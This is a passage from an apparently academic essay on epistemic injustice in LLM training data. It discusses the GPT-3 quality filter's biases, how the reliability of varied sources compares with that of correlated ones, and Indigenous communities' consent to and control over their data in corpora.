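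Other absences are less like disbelief. Gujarati is scarce in Common Crawl, but not because anyone judged Gujarati speakers' writing unworthy of belief. Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* also discusses people whom nobody asks, because others assume in advance that their word is worth little. Web crawlers collect text without asking anyone for it, so this description fits best when developers could easily include a group's writing but don't think it worth the trouble.

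### Reliable witnesses and varied ones

One objection to balancing a corpus is that developers should favour reliable pages, whoever wrote them. If they added careless pages about drug doses for the sake of balance, the model would learn more wrong doses, which would not help the people those pages were meant to represent.

This is a good objection to balancing the corpus at the expense of reliability, but a weak defence of the GPT-3 filter. Gururangan and colleagues gave the filter about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers had rated high or low for accuracy, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. On essays from an English exam, the filter's score depended far more on the topic than on the examiners' mark. If the filter doesn't select for accuracy, developers could remove its bias against rural newspapers without making the corpus less reliable.

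A narrow group of witnesses can also be less reliable than a varied one. Suppose three journalists are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, but all rely on the same press office and so make the same mistakes. Their majority is also right 80% of the time. Three independent witnesses who are each right only 75% of the time have a correct majority in

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 84%

of cases. If they are each right 70% of the time, however, the figure is 78% and the journalists do better. Variety therefore helps only if the additional witnesses are fairly good and make different mistakes.

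Reliability also depends on the subject. The residents of Flint could not tell how much lead was in their water by looking at it, but by Elizabeth Fricker's standard they were competent to say that it was brown. A filter that gives each page a single quality score can't account for this. Scoring pages for truth instead of style would not necessarily solve the problem. Kay and colleagues warn that any algorithm that assigns credibility automatically may itself cause testimonial injustice.

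Increasing a language's share of the corpus can conflict with keeping the corpus accurate. If most of the medical text in a language comes from one unreliable forum, developers who repeat that text to increase the language's share will also repeat the forum's errors. The model would learn more from better text, but someone first has to write or translate it.

### Communities that refuse

Some people don't want their words in a corpus. Lucy and colleagues note that writers who object to training on grounds of copyright or consent may prefer to be excluded. Gururangan and colleagues used the school newspaper articles only for evaluation and did not release them, partly because they had not asked the writers for consent.

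For many Indigenous communities, the main issue is who has authority over their knowledge. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recognition tools from recordings contributed by speakers of te reo Māori. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and has declined to give them to large technology companies. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance (2019) similarly call for Indigenous peoples to control data about themselves and benefit from its use.

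Refusal differs from Dotson's smothering because speakers who refuse have an audience and choose to keep others out of it. Neither leaves any text in a corpus, so the two can't be told apart there. A developer who finds little writing by some group would have to ask its members whether they want to contribute more.

Some projects ask people to help choose what a corpus contains. In December 2024, Common Crawl launched its Web Languages Project, which invited speakers of languages other than English to submit website addresses. This gives speakers some influence, but the person who submits an address may not have written the site or have any right to speak for the community. Kay and colleagues recommend adding the accounts of under-represented groups with their consent and involvement, and suggest that public trusts could look after the data. They concede that participatory methods are not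 widely used in the AI industry.

Website owners can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. This protects only the copy on their own site, and only from crawlers that comply. If other sites have copied a community's stories, developers can still collect them there, as Falcon's developers did with Wikipedia articles.

If eavesdroppers can learn from testimony, as some theories hold, a model could be justified in believing such a story. Whether developers may collect the story is a separate question, because someone can gain knowledge from a letter she had no right to open.
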